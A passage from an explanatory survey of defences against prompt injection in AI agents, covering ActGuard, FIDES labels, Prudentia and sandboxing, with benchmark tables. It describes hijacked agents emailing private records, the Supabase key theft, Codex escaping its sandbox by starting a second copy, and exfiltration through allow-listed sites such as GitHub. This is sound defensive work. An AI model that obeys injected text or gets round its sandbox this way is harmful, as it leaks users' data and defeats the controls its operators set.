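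Another acknowledged limit is that if the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but can't verify the amount or recipient. An attacker who can change the bill can therefore change the payment.

### ActGuard: predicting one step at a time

In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts one to three tools it might need next each time it chooses a call, instead of making a complete plan. These predictions change as the agent learns more, and they don't restrict it. A call to an unexpected tool only triggers an investigation.

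ActGuard then looks for the passage that caused the surprise. It compares how likely a model is to choose the unexpected tool with how likely it is to choose the expected one, first with all the text and then with one passage removed:

Δ(*s*) = *M*(all text) − *M*(all text except *s*)

Here *M* is the log-probability of the unexpected tool minus that of the expected tool, each divided by the length of the tool's name. If Δ(*s*) is above zero, passage *s* pushed the choice towards the unexpected tool. A second model checks the suspicious passages for injections. ActGuard deletes only the passages this model flags, and the agent chooses again.

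When the tool was expected, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the source of the call's arguments. In the manager's case, this should lead from the unfamiliar email address to the hidden text on the supplier's page. The search was the most important part of the system. Without it, the attack success rate in one group of AgentDyn tasks rose from 3% to 24.5%.

Wang and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDyn, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of them, DRIFT, also begins with a plan but can approve changes to it later.

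| Defence | Users' tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 51.1% | 54 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 212 |
| DRIFT | 19.1% | 3.6% | 237 |
| ActGuard | 47.5% | 2.1% | 106 |

The agent completed more tasks under attack with ActGuard than with no defence, because a hijacked agent often neglects the user's request. Without attacks, the agent completed 29 of the 60 tasks with ActGuard and 28 without it. ActGuard's main drawback is therefore the extra time it takes.

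ActGuard provides no guarantee, because both the search for suspicious passages and the final judgement rely on models, and either can be wrong. The agent also makes its predictions after reading earlier tool results. An injection that delays its request by a step might therefore make the harmful tool look expected, leaving only the check on arguments to catch it. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks aimed at ActGuard itself, repeating the injection many times and telling the checking model to approve it. Neither raised the success rate.

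### FIDES: how labels spread

Information-flow control labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks tool calls that would send it somewhere it isn't allowed. CaMeL combines this with a fixed plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose one step at a time and relies more heavily on the labels.

Each piece of data has two labels. One records whether it is trusted (*T*) or untrusted (*U*), and the other lists who may read it. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result's label combines the restrictions on both, written ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*). Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, so *T* ⊔ *U* = *U*. Only people on both lists may read the result.

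In an ordinary agent with such labels, the manager's task would go as follows:

1. The order record enters the context. It is trusted, and only the manager and the accountant may read it.
2. The supplier's page enters the context. Anyone may read it, but it is untrusted.
3. The context is now untrusted, and only the manager and the accountant may read what the model produces from it. Nobody can tell which words influenced the model, so every later call gets both labels.
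4. If the assistant saves notes in a file, the file gets the labels too. An agent that reads the file next week will again have an untrusted context, provided that it uses the same system of labels.

The last step addresses a problem with planted instructions that persist, because text saved from a web page no longer looks like the user's own. It wouldn't help with a file saved by a browser unless the system treated unlabelled files as untrusted.

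Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if its context is trusted, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Emailing the order record to a stranger breaks both rules. By the researchers' own count, 152 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the rules were in force.

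The second rule could also have stopped the Supabase theft, in which an agent copied secret keys into a support ticket. But a developer would have had to label the ticket table as readable by customers, and the rule can fail if a person or program sets a label incorrectly.

### When labels block useful work

The first rule causes most of the problems. Once the assistant has read the supplier's page, it can't take any consequential action for the rest of the session, such as ordering the paper, even if the manager asked it to. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this problem. They ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rule blocks the payment.

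FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. The model can pass a variable to another tool, or use an isolated model to query its contents, without making its own context untrusted. The model can also open the variable, but restrictions then apply.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
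|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered part of what the rules cost, except in travel, where the rules allowed most tools anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel result to 68%. Better models can't remove the whole cost, though. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as ones in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. (Li and colleagues' count of six is evidently based on a narrower definition.)

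For some of these tasks, the agent needs to learn only a little from the untrusted text. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering a question with yes or no, such as whether the supplier has the paper in stock. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on it. A wrong answer might lead the agent to order paper that is out of stock, but it wouldn't make the agent send the order record to a stranger.

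FIDES also allows some small leaks. If the agent fetches one page when an order is large and another when it is small, the website's owner can learn something about the order without receiving any labelled data. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any outside call after the agent had read private data.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is misleading because the protected agents had to work without human help, while the unprotected agent could take any action. Many real products instead ask a person to approve each risky action.

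They therefore counted how many tasks each agent completed without needing any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24% of tasks this way. Simple labels raised the share to 36%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59% by telling the agent about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. By this measure, labels save people work because the agent has to ask only about actions that the rules don't already allow.

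Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But vouching for text is a harder decision, because someone who glances at an email or web page may miss hidden text, and vouching for it would turn an attacker's instruction into trusted data. For a page from an unknown company, approving the final action is probably safer.

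### Confinement: isolating files and the network

Fixed plans and labels require developers to build the agent in a particular way. But confinement works with almost any agent, because the operating system enforces it without inspecting the agent's reasoning or inputs. File isolation limits which folders the agent and its commands can use, and network isolation limits which sites they can contact.

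Anthropic argues, in connection with Claude Code, that an agent needs both file isolation and network isolation. An agent with file isolation alone can still send out anything in the folders it is allowed to read, such as a project's source code or a password saved in its settings. An agent with network isolation alone may be able to change a startup script or settings file that another program relies on. That program runs outside the restrictions and can contact the attacker on the agent's behalf. In the Downloads folder attack, Codex similarly got around its sandbox by starting a second copy of itself.

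The two kinds of isolation interrupt different pairings:

| Pairing | What file isolation does | What network isolation does |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch and file reading | Protects private files outside the permitted folders | Keeps file contents from going to sites that aren't permitted |
| Web fetch and file writing | Prevents changes to settings and startup files elsewhere on the computer | Nothing, once the text has arrived |
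| File writing and command execution | Limits which files a malicious script can read or damage | Stops the script from downloading more code or contacting its author |
| Database query and a table the attacker can read | Nothing, if the database is on a server | Nothing, if the agent may contact the database |

File isolation also doesn't protect settings files inside the permitted folder, so they need separate protection. In the 2025 flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the dangerous files were in the user's own project, where a coding agent normally has to write.

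If the office assistant's email tool is an MCP server outside the sandbox, the assistant can ask it to send the order record without making a connection that the operating system would block. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox has this limitation. To confine the assistant properly, the company would have to restrict the email tool too, for example by allowing only recipients inside the company. That would keep the record from the stranger while still letting the assistant send the accountant the comparison.

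How much confinement reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how narrow the limits are. An assistant that only needs pages from a few known suppliers would lose little if it could fetch nothing else, but the same limit would remove most of the usefulness of a research assistant that has to search the whole web.

### Permitted sites where anyone can collect data

Most developers who isolate an agent's network draw up an allow-list of the sites it may contact. A coding agent usually needs GitHub and a few package libraries, so these are natural choices. But anyone can open a GitHub account and anyone can read a public project there, so an attacker can use GitHub to collect stolen data without running a server.

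The GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025 would have worked despite such a list, because all of the agent's traffic went to GitHub. The list controls which company receives the data, but not which of that company's customers can read it. File-sharing services, online forms and cloud storage have the same problem, because the attacker and the victim may use the same web address with different accounts.

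Developers can limit where the agent sends data by giving it a login that can write to only one private project and blocking it from using any other login. Otherwise, an attacker could include the password or key for their own account in the injected text, and the agent could use it to send data to that account. An ordinary allow-list wouldn't block this, since the data would still be going to a permitted site.

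A table that outsiders can read creates the same weakness inside the company's own systems, as in the Supabase case. If the supplier can see messages about its orders on the company's purchasing website, the injected text could include an instruction to add the order record to one of those messages. The assistant could do this through its usual database connection, without using a forbidden file or website.
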